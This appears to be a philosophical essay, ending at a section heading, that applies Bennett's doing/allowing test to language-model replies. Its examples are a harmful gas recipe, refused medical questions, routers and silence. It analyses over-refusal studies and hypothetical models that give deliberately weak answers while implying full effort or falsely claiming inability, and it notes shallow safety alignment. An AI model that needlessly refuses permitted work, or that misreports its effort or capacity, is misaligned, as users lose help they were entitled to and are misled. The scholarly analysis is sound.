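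We could group replies by a fixed rule instead of choosing the groups ourselves. For instance, two replies could belong together only if each implies the other, so that every distinct message counts once. Suppose a reply could include or leave out each of *k* independent statements. There are then 2<sup>*k*</sup> possible messages, and exactly half of them include any given statement. If the patient needs ten particular instructions, only one message in 1,024 contains them all, so the refusal counts as an allowing. If the patient needs only one, such as "don't stop suddenly", half of the messages contain it and the test gives no verdict. Like counting, this measure works only for complicated messages.

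Grouping outputs by meaning is also wrong in some cases, because outputs with the same meaning can fall on opposite sides of Bennett's line. "The museum is open until five" and "You can visit the museum until five" mean much the same thing, but only the first opens the floodgate. Likewise, a short answer means the same as that answer repeated for 100,000 tokens, but only the repeated version exceeds the user's budget.

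Bennett tried something similar with three stories about an African village in need. In Suit, he launches a lawsuit that deprives the village of a thousand dollars it would otherwise have had. In Cancel, he learns that his accountant believes he is supposed to sign over a thousand of Bennett's dollars to the village, and tells the accountant not to. In Nohelp, he could give the village a thousand dollars but doesn't. His test classifies Suit and Cancel as doings and Nohelp as an allowing, because launching a lawsuit and instructing an accountant both take fairly specific movements.

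Many people would rather group Cancel with Nohelp, since both seem to be ways of not giving money to the village. Bennett saw that he could get this result by filling the square with the things the person could do with his money, such as buying bonds, giving it to his children, building a swimming pool or giving it to the village, instead of the ways he could move. If these four options take up equal space, only 75% of the square leaves the village without the money, but a longer list of purchases would raise that share. Cancel and Nohelp would then both be allowings. Suit would presumably remain a doing, because hardly any way of using his own money would take away the village's.

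Bennett found this natural but rejected it, because he had tailored the space to these three stories and couldn't see how to generalise it. A list of things a model could do in a reply, such as answer, decline, warn or ask a question, has the same weakness. It seems natural for the patient's question but doesn't work for the floodgate, and the verdict depends on how many entries are under each heading.

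Bennett wondered whether people might combine specificity, probability and difficulty, or divide the space differently in different contexts. If they did, he noted, the distinction might matter morally in some cases and not in others. But he called this idle speculation because he couldn't find a way to turn it into a definite proposal. Such a proposal would need a rule for choosing the measure before we know what answer it gives. Without such a rule, we could use difficulty for the budget overrun and counting for the recipe because they give the answers we expected, and Bennett rejected that kind of tailoring in his own example.

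## Is a harmful completion a doing?

In the dangerous instruction case, a model gives a user working steps for making a poisonous gas, the user follows them, and a neighbour ends up in hospital. We will count outputs rather than weigh them by probability, because weighing them would make the verdict on this reply depend on which outputs the model tends to produce. As before, the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens and a reply can be up to 1,000 tokens long.

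Suppose the steps take up 200 tokens. A generous estimate would allow a hundred suitable choices at every position, which gives 100<sup>200</sup>, or 10<sup>400</sup>, ways to word them. In a full-length reply, the steps could begin at any of 801 positions, and the other 800 tokens could be anything. The share of outputs that contain the steps is therefore at most about

$$s \le \frac{801 \times 10^{400} \times (10^5)^{800}}{(10^5)^{1000}} = 801 \times 10^{-600} \approx 10^{-597}$$

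Nearly every other output would have left the neighbour unharmed. The relevant fact is that the model wrote a version of the steps that the user would follow. Few possible outputs make that fact true, so it is a positive fact, and the harm is a doing by Bennett's test.

The estimate could be wrong by hundreds of orders of magnitude without changing this verdict. If the steps still worked when scattered through the reply, there would be about 10<sup>216</sup> ways to place 200 tokens among 1,000 positions, and the share would still be no more than about 10<sup>-384</sup>. If the steps had to be in one piece, the share would reach 1% only if about one in every 80,000 strings of 200 tokens were a working recipe.

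The user still had to decide to follow the steps, but that doesn't make the model's reply a case of allowing. Bennett says in the lectures that if I hire or force someone to kill a woman, she dies because of something I did, even though I didn't kill her. Donagan gave other people's choices a larger role. If you start a fire and I could have stopped you, he would say that I did not allow it to start, because it came about through your agency. Bennett prefers to ask separately whether someone else's agency was involved and whether the outcome depended on a positive or a negative fact about my conduct. So the model's reply can be a doing even if we would say that the user, not the model, poisoned the neighbour.

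### The outcome and the reader

The calculation assumed that the user had no other way to get the recipe. Suppose instead that he owns a book that gives the recipe in different words, and that he was going to use the book that evening. The model gives him its own version, and he follows that instead. The neighbour would have been safe only if the model had talked the user out of the plan. The verdict now depends on how we describe the outcome.

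| Outcome | User has no other source | User owns the book |
|---|---|---|
| The user received these steps, in these words | Doing | Doing |
| The user was able to make the gas | Doing | No relevance |
| The neighbour was harmed | Doing | Allowing |

In the first row, only one wording counts, so the share is even smaller, at about 10<sup>-997</sup>. In the second, the reply made no difference to whether a user with the book could make the gas. In the third, nearly all possible outputs would have failed to dissuade him, so the harm counts as an allowing. These results are consistent because the test always classifies conduct relative to an outcome. But anyone who wants to know whether the model did the *harm* has to look at the last row, where the presence of the book changes the answer even though nobody opened it.

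The outcome also depends on what the reader can understand. Steps in Latin are harmless if the user can't read or translate them. This makes little difference to the verdict, because even if the user had software that could decode a million languages and ciphers, each allowing as many wordings as English, the share would rise only to about 10<sup>-591</sup>.

An expert needs less from the model. A chemist who lacks only one temperature could get it from a sentence. Counting gave unstable verdicts when a single word anywhere in the output could open a floodgate. The chemist's case is different because she would not trust a number buried in pages of gibberish. If the reply has to make sense for at least its first ten tokens, with a hundred sensible choices for each, then at most one output in 10<sup>30</sup> could help her, however high the length cap is.

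What the reader would do without a useful answer matters more. Suppose two people each ask whether a poisonous mushroom is safe to eat, and the model tells both of them "yes". The first would have thrown the mushroom away unless the model reassured her. Few of the model's possible outputs would have reassured her, so her poisoning is a doing. The second would have eaten the mushroom unless the model warned him. Hardly any possible outputs contain a warning, so his poisoning is an allowing, even though he read the same false answer and relied on it.

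### The second assassin

The second mushroom eater and the user with the book would both have gone ahead without the model's help. In the original 2002 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on doing and allowing harm, Frances Howard-Snyder based one of the most persistent objections to Bennett's test on this kind of backup.

In Howard-Snyder's version of the story about the assassin Sassan, the second assassin, Baxter, has no bulletproof shield. Sassan knows that if he hesitates, Baxter will shoot Victor, and that he could save Victor by turning his gun on Baxter. Victor's death therefore depends on what Sassan does, so the test applies. Sassan shoots Victor, who dies instantly. Since most of the other ways Sassan could have moved would have led Baxter to fire, the test implies that Sassan merely allowed Victor to die. Howard-Snyder replies that "a clearer case of killing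 is impossible to find".

Bennett answered her in correspondence, according to the notes to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. He suggested that the outcome to consider is Victor's death at a certain time *T*, or no later than *T*. Baxter would have needed a moment to notice Sassan's hesitation and fire, so most of the ways Sassan could have moved would have led to a later death. Victor's death at *T* is therefore a doing.

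Howard-Snyder then changes the timing so that a bullet can kill Victor only during one fraction of a second, and Baxter is closer or has a faster gun. Baxter can wait until Sassan can no longer shoot in time, then kill Victor at exactly *T*. Most of Sassan's possible movements now lead to Victor's death at *T*, so Sassan's conduct again counts as an allowing under the test.

Howard-Snyder also considers narrower outcomes. One is that *this* bullet killed Victor, but the same bullet could still have killed him if Baxter had a switch that fires Sassan's gun. Another is that *Sassan* killed Victor, but that assumes what Bennett's test is supposed to establish. A defender might also say that Baxter would have caused a different death. Howard-Snyder replies that this treats the death as an event, whereas Bennett's test is about facts.

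Howard-Snyder also gives a less contrived example of a backup. Franz, an SS officer, tortures someone to death. If he had stayed at home with a sore throat, his colleague Hans would have done the same thing in the same way at the same time. She aimed this example at a different account of doing and allowing, but it shows how easily an organisation can provide a backup like Baxter.

### The second model

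Suppose a company's router sends each request to a first model. If the reply doesn't contain what the user asked for, the router discards it and sends the request to a second model, which always complies. The first model can prevent the second from answering only by starting its own reply with the token "halt", which closes the conversation.

The user asks for the gas recipe and the first model provides it, so the router never calls the second model. Only about one possible output in 100,000 begins with "halt" and would have prevented the neighbour's illness. The rest would have led to it, through either the first model's recipe or the second's, so by Bennett's test the first model merely allowed it. If we removed the "halt" option, no output could have protected the neighbour, and the first model's conduct would be irrelevant to the illness. But the model has given the same recipe to the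 same user as in the original case, where the harm counted as a doing.

This result depends on a detail of the router that would rarely matter in practice. Suppose the router calls the second model only when the first reply is a refusal, and passes everything else on to the user. Most possible outputs are gibberish, which the user would now receive instead of a recipe. If a refusal takes at least 20 tokens, with a hundred choices for each, refusals make up no more than about 10<sup>-57</sup> of the output space. The outputs that lead to the harm, recipes and refusals, are still a tiny share of that space, so the harm is a doing again. If the first model only ever answers this request with a recipe or a refusal, users could not tell the two routers apart. Weighting outputs by probability would remove the difference, but it would make the harm an allowing under both routers, because nearly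 all of the model's likely replies would lead to it.

A harness can also resample, which means drawing replies from the same model until one contains an answer. If each draw has a 0.1% chance of producing the recipe, a thousand draws will produce it at least once about 63% of the time, and five thousand about 99.3% of the time. Suppose the harness will keep drawing until it gets the recipe, and gets it on the first draw. Almost any other first draw would also have led to the recipe eventually, so under Bennett's test the first draw, judged on its own, only allowed the harm.

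Bennett's test can avoid this result, because the later draws would have been the same model's outputs. A lone assassin's first shot is not a mere allowing just because he would have fired again if he had missed. Since the harness shows the user only one reply, we can treat all the draws as parts of a single turn. At most a fraction of about 10<sup>-591</sup> of all possible series of a million draws contain a recipe, so the harm is a doing. This solution doesn't work for the router, because the second model is a different agent. It is unclear whether it would work if the router called another copy of the first model, since Bennett's definitions don't settle whether two copies are one agent.

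### Would a narrower outcome help?

Bennett's reply about the time of death is weaker for models than for assassins. Suppose the second model would have delivered the recipe three seconds later. The first model's reply is then a doing relative to the fact that the user had the recipe by a certain second. But if the user was going to wait until that evening to make the gas, the neighbour would have fallen ill at the same time either way. The company could also remove the delay by calling both models at once and keeping the second reply in reserve, which is much easier to arrange than Baxter's perfectly timed shot.

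Appealing to the exact wording doesn't help, because the gas harmed the neighbour and the phrasing of the instructions made no difference to that. The second model would almost certainly have phrased the steps differently, but the router could have stored the first model's recipe from an earlier conversation and sent that instead, much as Baxter's switch fires Sassan's own gun.

Narrowing the outcome can also turn clear allowings into doings. In Stayback, Agent lets the vehicle roll over the cliff while he makes a daisy chain. Very few of his possible movements would have led to the vehicle's destruction *while he was making a daisy chain*, so under Bennett's test his conduct counts as a doing with respect to that combined outcome. If we could choose any description, we could make almost anything a doing. We need a reason to prefer one description, and that reason can't depend on the verdict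 we want.

A defender could choose "the user got the recipe from the first model" as the outcome. This doesn't beg the question as "Sassan killed Victor" does, because we can tell from a log which model wrote a reply without deciding whether the model did or allowed any harm. But this outcome establishes only the undisputed fact that the model wrote the recipe.

For some outcomes, it matters which model wrote the recipe. Woollard points out that not every consequence of conduct is causal. Someone who has promised not to sit down breaks the promise by sitting down, but doesn't cause it to break in the way that a push causes a vehicle to roll. Suppose the company has a rule that forbids the first model, but not the second, from giving out such recipes. Only the first model's recipe could break the rule, so the breach is a doing whether or not there is a backup. The neighbour's illness is different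 because either model's recipe could have led to it.

Woollard's repair to the test, which counts how many of the agent's options would have made the relevant fact true, is more successful. It fits her view that Agent's push destroys the vehicle even if someone else would otherwise have pushed it. *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I* contrasts Sassan's shot with a case in which he makes a daisy chain and leaves the killing to Baxter. The relevant fact is that he pulled the trigger in the first case and that he didn't shoot Baxter in the second.

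The repaired test also handles the router sensibly. When the first model supplies the recipe, the relevant fact is that it wrote working steps. Only about 10<sup>-597</sup> of its possible outputs would have made that true, so the harm is a doing. When it refuses and the second model supplies the recipe, the relevant fact about the first model is that it didn't write "halt". About 99.999% of its possible outputs would have made that true, so the harm is something it allowed. The false answer to the second mushroom eater also becomes a doing, if he ate the mushroom because of it.

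With this repair, we can no longer find the relevant fact by Bennett's method. Whichever model supplied the recipe, the weakest fact that guarantees the neighbour's illness is that the first model didn't write "halt". Woollard relies instead on our intuitive ability to pick out the right fact. This may be easier for text than for movements, because the harness can record which model's words the user read.

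Howard-Snyder's explanation of her own example supports this approach. She thinks we count Sassan's shot as a doing because physical forces run from him to Victor, which doesn't happen when someone merely watches a person drown. The first model's recipe reaches the user, who acts on it, but nobody sees a refusal that the router discards.

### When in the reply does the doing happen?

A model could stop partway through writing a recipe, so we can apply the test at any point in the reply by holding the text so far fixed and counting the possible continuations. Suppose the original model, with no backup, begins the 200-token recipe at once, the user needs all of it, and the steps work only if nothing interrupts them. If each remaining token has a hundred suitable choices, the shares are roughly as follows.

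| Tokens of the recipe already written | Share of continuations that lead to the harm |
|---:|---:|
| 0 | 10<sup>-600</sup> |
| 100 | 10<sup>-300</sup> |
| 190 | 10<sup>-30</sup> |
| 199 | 0.1% |
| 200 | Nearly 100% |

Finishing the recipe is a doing up to its last token, because almost any other continuation would leave the user without something he needs. After that, the harm will follow unless the model adds something that stops him, such as a convincing statement that the steps are wrong, and very few continuations would do that. If the model fills the rest of the reply with tips on cleaning glassware, its failure to stop him is an allowing. If he has been reading the reply as it appears and has already left with the recipe, nothing the model adds is relevant to the harm.

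This is much like Push. Agent can stop halfway through his push, but once the vehicle is rolling beyond his reach, it makes no difference whether he waves his arms or sits down. What he does afterwards doesn't change whether the push counts as a doing.

The table treats all the remaining tokens as open, including those that the model would almost never write. But a model may be practically certain to give the recipe long before it finishes writing it. In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) developed a way to find where an answer becomes settled. They had GPT-3.5 answer a question, then returned to each token in the answer, tried other tokens that the model was fairly likely to write there, and sampled a batch of continuations from each. They used another model to extract the final answers, which they weighted by probability to see how the likely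 result changed from token to token.

For one trivia question, the most common final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney, until the 34th token, when it switched abruptly to a wrong one, Mia Sara. Bigelow and colleagues found many such "forking tokens" across seven tasks, including some punctuation marks and spaces. But the last few tokens of an answer usually follow almost automatically from the earlier ones.

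*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024) found that safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens of a reply. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) attributes this to weaker training signals at later positions. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found internal safety signals that grow stronger further into a reply. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trains models to assess a request before committing to a decision.

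These findings give another reason to judge whole replies rather than single tokens. Suppose a reply containing a harmful chemical recipe begins with "Sure,", and almost any other token in place of the comma would have led to a refusal. Applied to single tokens, Bennett's test then counts producing the comma as doing harm. If the model would have returned to the recipe after almost any change to a later token, the test counts producing each token of the chemistry as merely allowing harm. This is hard to accept, since the user needed the chemistry and not the comma.

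## Is a refusal an allowing?

In the case of the declined question, a patient asks a model how to reduce the dose of a medicine and falls ill after the model declines to advise them. Suppose that the refusal is three polite paragraphs long, that the patient was going to stop the medicine abruptly unless someone gave them better advice, and that they ask the model only once.

We can estimate how many replies would have kept this patient well, again with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a cap of 1,000. A full schedule for reducing the dose might take 50 tokens. With a hundred suitable choices for each token and 951 places where the schedule could begin, at most about 10<sup>-147</sup> of all outputs contain one. Shorter messages might also have worked, such as advice to keep taking the usual dose until a pharmacy opens. If the shortest of these takes ten tokens, the share of outputs that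 contain one is at most about

$$\frac{991 \times 100^{10} \times (10^5)^{990}}{(10^5)^{1000}} = 991 \times 10^{-30} \approx 10^{-27}$$

The relevant fact is that the model didn't give advice that would have kept the patient well. Nearly all its possible outputs would have made that true, including gibberish, jokes, recipes and every possible wording of the refusal. This makes it a negative fact on Bennett's test, so the model allowed the illness.

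The three paragraphs do not change this verdict. The fact that the model wrote them guarantees the illness, but it is much stronger than necessary, as is the fact that Agent made a daisy chain while the vehicle rolled past. Someone can allow an outcome without being idle, which is why Bennett criticised Warren Quinn for explaining the distinction as one between "action and inaction".

Bennett admitted in 1983 that some descriptions are awkward for his test. "I stayed at home last night" and "I didn't go out last night" describe the same fact, so it is hard to say whether something that happened as a result depended on a positive fact or a negative one. Refusing to answer and not answering are different facts, because a refusal is only one of a vast number of ways to leave a question unanswered. The illness depends on the weaker fact, that the question went unanswered.

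### One refusal, several outcomes

Now suppose a second patient gets the same three paragraphs, which include a sentence saying that the medicine can be dangerous. This patient planned to take the usual dose that night and collect more in the morning, but the sentence frightens them into stopping, and they develop the same illness as the first patient. If a frightening message takes at least ten tokens, at most about 10<sup>-27</sup> of the possible outputs would have had this effect, so the second patient's illness is a doing.

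Even for the first patient, the refusal can have effects besides the illness. The model might call the question irresponsible, so that the patient feels accused. It might add that nobody can reduce this medicine safely, so that the patient believes no help exists. Or it might give the number of a clinic that doesn't handle medicines, so that the patient spends an hour on hold. These effects are doings, because each needs particular words that very few outputs contain. The illness is still an allowing, and so is the patient's feeling of abandonment if any output except an answer would have led to it.

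So we can't say whether a refusal is a doing or an allowing until we name an outcome. Bennett explicitly uses "positive" and "negative" to relate conduct to an outcome, and doesn't apply them to conduct on its own.

Refusals of harmful requests often use words that might make a user feel accused. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 such requests to 16 models and used another model to label the replies. Of the replies that didn't comply, 70% gave an ethical reason, which blames the request. Another 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the model's rules, and 1% claimed the model was unable to help. Replies about suicide and self-harm were the most sympathetic, but around 40% of those refusals still presented the request as wrong. The researchers did not test how users felt, and most people who ask about their medicine are not asking for anything harmful.

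### What do refusals cost?

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, measured how refusals affect what users do next. A model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. If chance decides which happens, comparing what the users do next shows the effect of the refusal. Kireyev applied this method to conversation logs from 15 models, some of which appeared in two sets of logs. Thirteen combinations of model and log had enough data for a precise estimate. In seven of them, a refusal made users less likely to send another message, by 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points. The other six showed no clear effect.

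We can't tell from these figures whether the model's loss of users was a doing or an allowing, because the figures compare refusals with replies that were mostly attempts to answer. Some users may leave after anything except an answer. Nearly all possible outputs would have lost them, so the model allowed their departure. Others may leave because the refusal offended them, though they would have stayed after a joke or a page of nonsense, and in their case the loss is a doing. Telling the two groups apart would require a study of users who got neither an answer nor a refusal.

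*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) comes a little closer. In its experiment, 599 people each rated 18 replies, which included correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were most satisfied with the correct answers and least satisfied with the refusals, even though they recognised that the false answers were less accurate than the correct ones. Explaining a refusal made it more acceptable only when refusals were infrequent. The lower satisfaction with refusals than with false answers suggests that people dislike something about refusals besides the lack of a correct answer. But a plausible false answer is also a rare kind of output, so the experiment doesn't show how people would react to most alternatives.

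The most obvious downside of a refusal is that the user doesn't get help. In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) studied requests for help with breaking rules that don't deserve obedience, such as a housing policy that discriminates against families. They used a model to write 1,290 requests, some of which concerned fair rules, for comparison. In the rest, the authority was illegitimate, the rule was unjust or absurd, someone was applying it unfairly, or the user had a good reason for an exception. They sent the requests to 18 configurations of models from seven families, and another model sorted the replies into help, "hard refusal" and deflection. A deflection contains plenty of material, such as sympathy or general information, but doesn't help the user do what they asked about.

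The models declined to help in 75.4% of 19,430 replies about rules that didn't deserve obedience. They still declined 59.6% of the time when the help needed no independently dangerous knowledge, so danger doesn't seem to explain all the refusals. The grading model marked 57.5% of the replies as considering whether the rule deserved obedience, though human reviewers thought these grades were too generous. Help rates ranged from 7.7% for a small version of GPT-5.4 to 58% for Grok-4. Grok-4 also helped users break a third of the fair rules, so it seems to be more permissive rather than better at telling the two kinds of rule apart.

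Bennett's test counts both hard refusals and deflections as allowings if the outcome is that the user got no usable advice, because nearly every possible output would have had that result. Pattison and colleagues also worry about a slower harm. People used to share advice about unjust rules in public forums, and that store of advice may stop growing if they ask models instead. No single reply could prevent this, so a single refusal is neither positively nor negatively relevant to it, although millions of refusals together might be.

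Needless refusals in medicine are harder to summarise because the rates vary so much between tests. In *HealMed*, none of the four models refused a question in English or German, but GPT-4o refused 2% of those in Zulu. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (2026) reports refusal rates from 8% to 99.4% on five of eight benchmarks. On one set of rare-disease cases, the model refused almost all questions about inborn metabolic disorders but answered far more of those about autoimmune diseases in adults. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), Claude Opus 5 refused ten of 610 conversations about mental health. Those ten were mostly questions about psychiatric medicines and requests from clinicians, so they resemble the patient's question, although the model gave empty responses instead of declining in words. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health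 Attendant Control* (2026), 72 models refused an average of 11.9% of harmless instructions for a robot that looks after patients. None of these figures measures how many people came to harm.

### Partial, false and weak answers

Many replies fall between a plain refusal and a good answer. If the first patient will fall ill without good advice, Bennett's test gives the same verdict on every reply that fails to keep them well. The patient and the surroundings are the same in each case, so the same set of outputs would keep the patient well. The relevant fact about each failing reply is that it contains no advice that would have done so, which is true of all but a fraction of about 10<sup>-27</sup> of the possible outputs.

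The differences appear for patients who would have been safe if the model had written almost anything else. The table assumes that a message needs at least 20 tokens to pass for medical advice and at least 10 to have any of the other effects.

| Reply | Relevant fact about the model | Share of outputs, at most | Verdict on the harm |
|---|---|---:|---|
| Partial answer: the first steps of a schedule, without the risky last one | It gave steps that the patient started and couldn't finish safely | 10<sup>-57</sup> | Doing |
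| False "I cannot do that" | It convinced the patient that no AI system could help, so they didn't try another | 10<sup>-27</sup> | Doing |
| Weak answer passed off as full effort | It gave vague advice that led the patient to cancel a call to a pharmacist | 10<sup>-57</sup> | Doing |
| Refusal that points to help | It sent the patient to the wrong service, when they were about to ring the right one | 10<sup>-27</sup> | Doing |
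| Correct answer buried in warnings | It frightened the patient into throwing the medicine away | 10<sup>-27</sup> | Doing |

Partial answers show why the strength of a refusal is a poor guide to whether it does or allows harm. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) includes a scale from 1, for a direct answer, to 5, for scolding the user or shutting down the conversation. Grade 2 covers both leaving out key details and declining the exact request but offering a useful alternative. Leaving out details can lead a patient into danger, while offering an alternative can keep them out of it. Even a grade 5 reply to the patient who was going to stop the medicine anyway only allows the illness.

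A model that falsely claims it cannot help also gives the patient a false belief. Relative to that belief, the reply is a doing, because few of the model's possible outputs would have produced that belief. This holds even if the reply only allowed the illness. So when we say that a model lied to a patient and let them fall ill, we are classifying the same reply as a doing relative to the belief and an allowing relative to the illness.

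Whether the model gave a weak answer deliberately does not affect the test's result, because intentions can be left out for the same reason as knowledge. A model that holds back a better answer therefore gets the same result as one that writes the same words because it has no better answer. The deception may still be a reason to judge the first model's reply more harshly, and may make that reply more dangerous than an open refusal. Nahar and colleagues found that people preferred false answers to refusals, so people may be more likely to stop looking for help after a weak answer than after a refusal, though the experiment did not test this.

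A refusal that points to help can rescue someone. Li and colleagues found that 55% of the refusals they studied offered to help with something else, and 39% supplied some safer information or guidance. If the patient rings the number in the refusal and a pharmacist helps them through the night, their recovery is a doing, since few outputs would have led them to ring. If nobody answers and the patient falls ill as they would have anyway, the illness is an allowing. The referral is then like Agent's kick in one of Bennett's echoes, which misses the rock.

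The order of the text matters when an answer comes with too many warnings. Suppose the first patient reads a correct schedule as it appears on the screen and decides to follow it, but then changes their mind because of the 800 tokens of warnings that come after it. If we apply the test to the whole reply, the illness counts as an allowing, because the patient would have fallen ill after nearly any other output too. It counts as a doing if we apply the test only to the text after the schedule, because the patient was safe by then and very few continuations would have changed their mind. The model has removed a barrier that it supplied itself, which matters on McMahan's view of such cases.

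### Should gibberish count?

The original refusal counts as an allowing because the test includes a huge number of outputs that no working model would send to a patient. If we count only sensible replies to a plain medical question, most would probably have helped. If 95% would have helped, for example, only 5% would have left the patient ill, and the refusal would count as a doing.

This has some merit. When people complain that a model refused to help them, they are comparing the refusal with an answer, not with a thousand random tokens. Woollard's remedy for the nearly paralysed man case might also support it, if gibberish isn't a real possibility for a well-trained model.

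But then the problem with greedy decoding would return. If we counted outputs that a model would never write as impossible, a model that always refuses this question would have no relevance to the illness. We would have to exclude gibberish because it isn't sensible, rather than because the model never writes it.

That creates a problem with Stayback, where most of the sensible things to do involve the rock. Bennett deliberately includes pointless and clumsy movements in the square, such as making a daisy chain, standing on one's head, or kicking at the rock and missing. If we removed them all, Agent would count as having destroyed the vehicle by leaving the rock where it was.

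We would also have to decide what "sensible" means. If it means only that a reply is coherent and gives what the user asked for, then most sensible replies to a request for poisonous gas contain a recipe, and a model that supplies one would only have allowed the neighbour's illness. If "sensible" means appropriate, most sensible replies decline the request for gas and answer the patient. Supplying the recipe and refusing the patient would then both be doings, which many people would find natural. But we would have reached those verdicts by first deciding what the model ought to say, which is the kind of moral input Bennett wanted to keep out. As with the unwatered houseplant, we may call the refusal a doing only because we believe answering was the model's job.

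Even with a neutral definition, the verdict would depend on the relative lengths of answers and refusals. Suppose a good answer takes 300 tokens, a refusal takes 60, and there are two sensible choices for each token. There are then about 10<sup>90</sup> answers and 10<sup>18</sup> refusals, so refusals are a tiny share of the total and the patient's illness counts as a doing under Bennett's test. If refusals took 300 tokens and a good answer only 60, the illness would count as an allowing. A developer could therefore change the verdict by training the model to write longer refusals.

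So anyone who accepts Bennett's verdict on Stayback has good reason to count gibberish among the possible replies. But the calculation assumed that gibberish would leave the patient as badly off as the refusal did, and someone who receives a page of nonsense will probably ask again. Suppose the patient would have asked again after nonsense but takes a clear refusal as final, and the model would have answered the second time. Then nearly all possible first replies would have led to good advice, and the refusal looks like a doing.

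We can treat this like the case of a harness that keeps drawing replies from one model. The second reply would also have been the model's own conduct, so we should count pairs of replies. In nearly all pairs, both replies are gibberish, so the model again allows the illness.

This doesn't work if the second reply comes from somewhere else. Suppose an app shows the user any readable reply but sends the question to a more reliable model if the reply is nonsense. If a readable reply has to make sense for at least its first 20 tokens, with a hundred sensible choices for each, at most one output in 10<sup>60</sup> is readable. Almost anything else the first model could have written would have got the patient a good answer from the second, so in this app the refusal is a doing. That isn't absurd, since the refusal kept the patient from help that was otherwise on its way. But the patient sees the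 same three paragraphs as before, so the text alone doesn't show whether the refusal is a doing or an allowing.

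## Is silence an allowing?

When the model gives an empty reply, it ends its turn without any text or tool call, and the patient falls ill, as when the model declines the question. Only a few outputs would have kept the patient well. They are the same in both cases, and the empty output isn't one of them. By Bennett's test, the model therefore allowed the illness, whether it wrote three polite paragraphs or nothing.

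By Bennett's test, silence counts as allowing most outcomes that follow it. Preventing an outcome usually takes particular words, and nearly all the other outputs the model could have produced lack them too. Standing still in Stayback is an allowing for the same reason.

But silence can have effects that a refusal doesn't. Suppose a blank screen makes the patient think the app has crashed, so they restart their phone and lose a half-written message to a pharmacist. Any visible text would have shown them that the app was working. Even if the vocabulary has a hundred tokens that consist only of spaces or line breaks, only about one in 10<sup>3000</sup> possible outputs would look blank, so the loss of the message is a doing.

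Silence can also do less damage than a refusal. This can happen with the app that shows the patient any readable reply but sends the question to a more reliable model if the reply is nonsense. If the app treats an empty reply as nonsense, silence gets the patient a good answer from the other model. A refusal is readable, so the app shows it to the patient instead.

### The immobility objection

The lost message resembles a kind of example that critics have long used against Bennett, in which something happens only if a person keeps still. Woollard lists Daniel Dinello (1971), Don Locke (1982) and Warren Quinn, in *Actions, intentions, and consequences* (1989), among the philosophers who have raised such cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two versions from Quinn's paper. In both, Henry can either move or stay completely still, and Bill's life depends on which Henry does.

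In the dust case, dust hangs in the air around Henry. If he stays completely still, some of it will settle and close a tiny electric circuit, setting off an explosion that will kill Bill. If Henry moves at all, the dust won't settle. In the detector case, any movement by Henry will trigger a motion detector and set off the explosion, so Bill will live only if Henry stays completely still.

Suppose Bill dies in both cases. In the dust case, nearly all of Henry's possible movements would have saved Bill, so by Bennett's test his stillness is a doing. In the detector case, nearly all of them would have killed Bill, so when Henry waves an arm, he merely allows Bill to die. Most people would say the opposite. Quinn adds that our moral judgements match this common view. It seems permissible for Henry to stay still in the dust case if that is necessary to save five other people, but not to move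 in the detector case for the same purpose. Some philosophers conclude that stillness can never be a doing, which the encyclopedia sums up as "You cannot do anything by doing nothing."

Bennett had already discussed a version of the dust case in his 1980 lectures, and he accepted the result. He thought that "Henry moves" rules out only one tiny part of the square ("Not that one"), while "Henry keeps still" specifies exactly what Henry did. Leibniz had argued the opposite, that rest is only the absence of movement, while to establish movement we must also add how much of it there is. Bennett replied that ruling out rest is enough to establish movement. "Henry moves" leaves the amount open.

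The same contrast is sharper for a language model. Of its 10<sup>5000</sup> possible outputs, "the model wrote nothing" describes only one, and "the model wrote something" describes all the rest.

### A watchdog and an alarm

We can build exact counterparts of Quinn's cases for a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a cap of 1,000.

In the watchdog case, a mine uses a model to write hourly safety reports. The harness includes a watchdog, a program that acts when an expected signal doesn't arrive. If the model's output is empty, the watchdog treats the system as broken and cuts the mine's power, which stops the ventilation. The model returns an empty output and a miner suffocates. Any other output, even gibberish, would have kept the ventilation on.

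In the alarm case, an engineer has mistakenly connected a fire alarm to a model's output. If the model produces even one token, the alarm fills the server room with a gas that puts out fires. The model writes "Good morning", and the gas kills a technician. Only an empty output would have left the technician unharmed.

| Case | Share of options that lead to the death | Verdict by Bennett's test | Likely intuition |
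|---|---|---|---|
| Dust: Henry stays still | One point in the square | Doing | Allowing |
| Detector: Henry waves an arm | All but one point | Allowing | Doing |
| Watchdog: the model is silent | One in 10<sup>5000</sup> | Doing | Allowing |
| Alarm: the model writes "Good morning" | All but one in 10<sup>5000</sup> | Allowing | Doing |

Requiring a stable division doesn't remove these verdicts. Even with a cap of one token, there are 100,001 possible outputs, and only one of them is empty. Raising the cap makes the division more uneven.

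The verdicts are less stable if the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose every output begins in a hidden reasoning section, the software shows only what comes after a special closing token, and the watchdog and the alarm respond only to visible text. At a cap of 1,000 tokens, only about 1% of the possible outputs contain the closing token, so about 99% show nothing. The miner's death is then an allowing and the technician's is a doing, which matches intuition. But at a cap of 1,000,000, about 99.995% of the possible outputs contain the closing token, and both verdicts reverse, even though a developer's choice of cap is a poor reason to change either of them.

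There is a case for calling the model's silence a doing. Suppose the harness cuts the mine's power only if the whole output is one particular password, 1,000 tokens long. If the model writes the password, it clearly does something that cuts the power. Now suppose the password shrinks to ten tokens, then to one, and then to none. At every stage, exactly one output cuts the power, and the effect on the miner is the same. Someone who thinks the last step turns a doing into an allowing has to explain why going from one token to none matters when going from 1,000 to one doesn't.

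### Do Bennett's replies work for a model?

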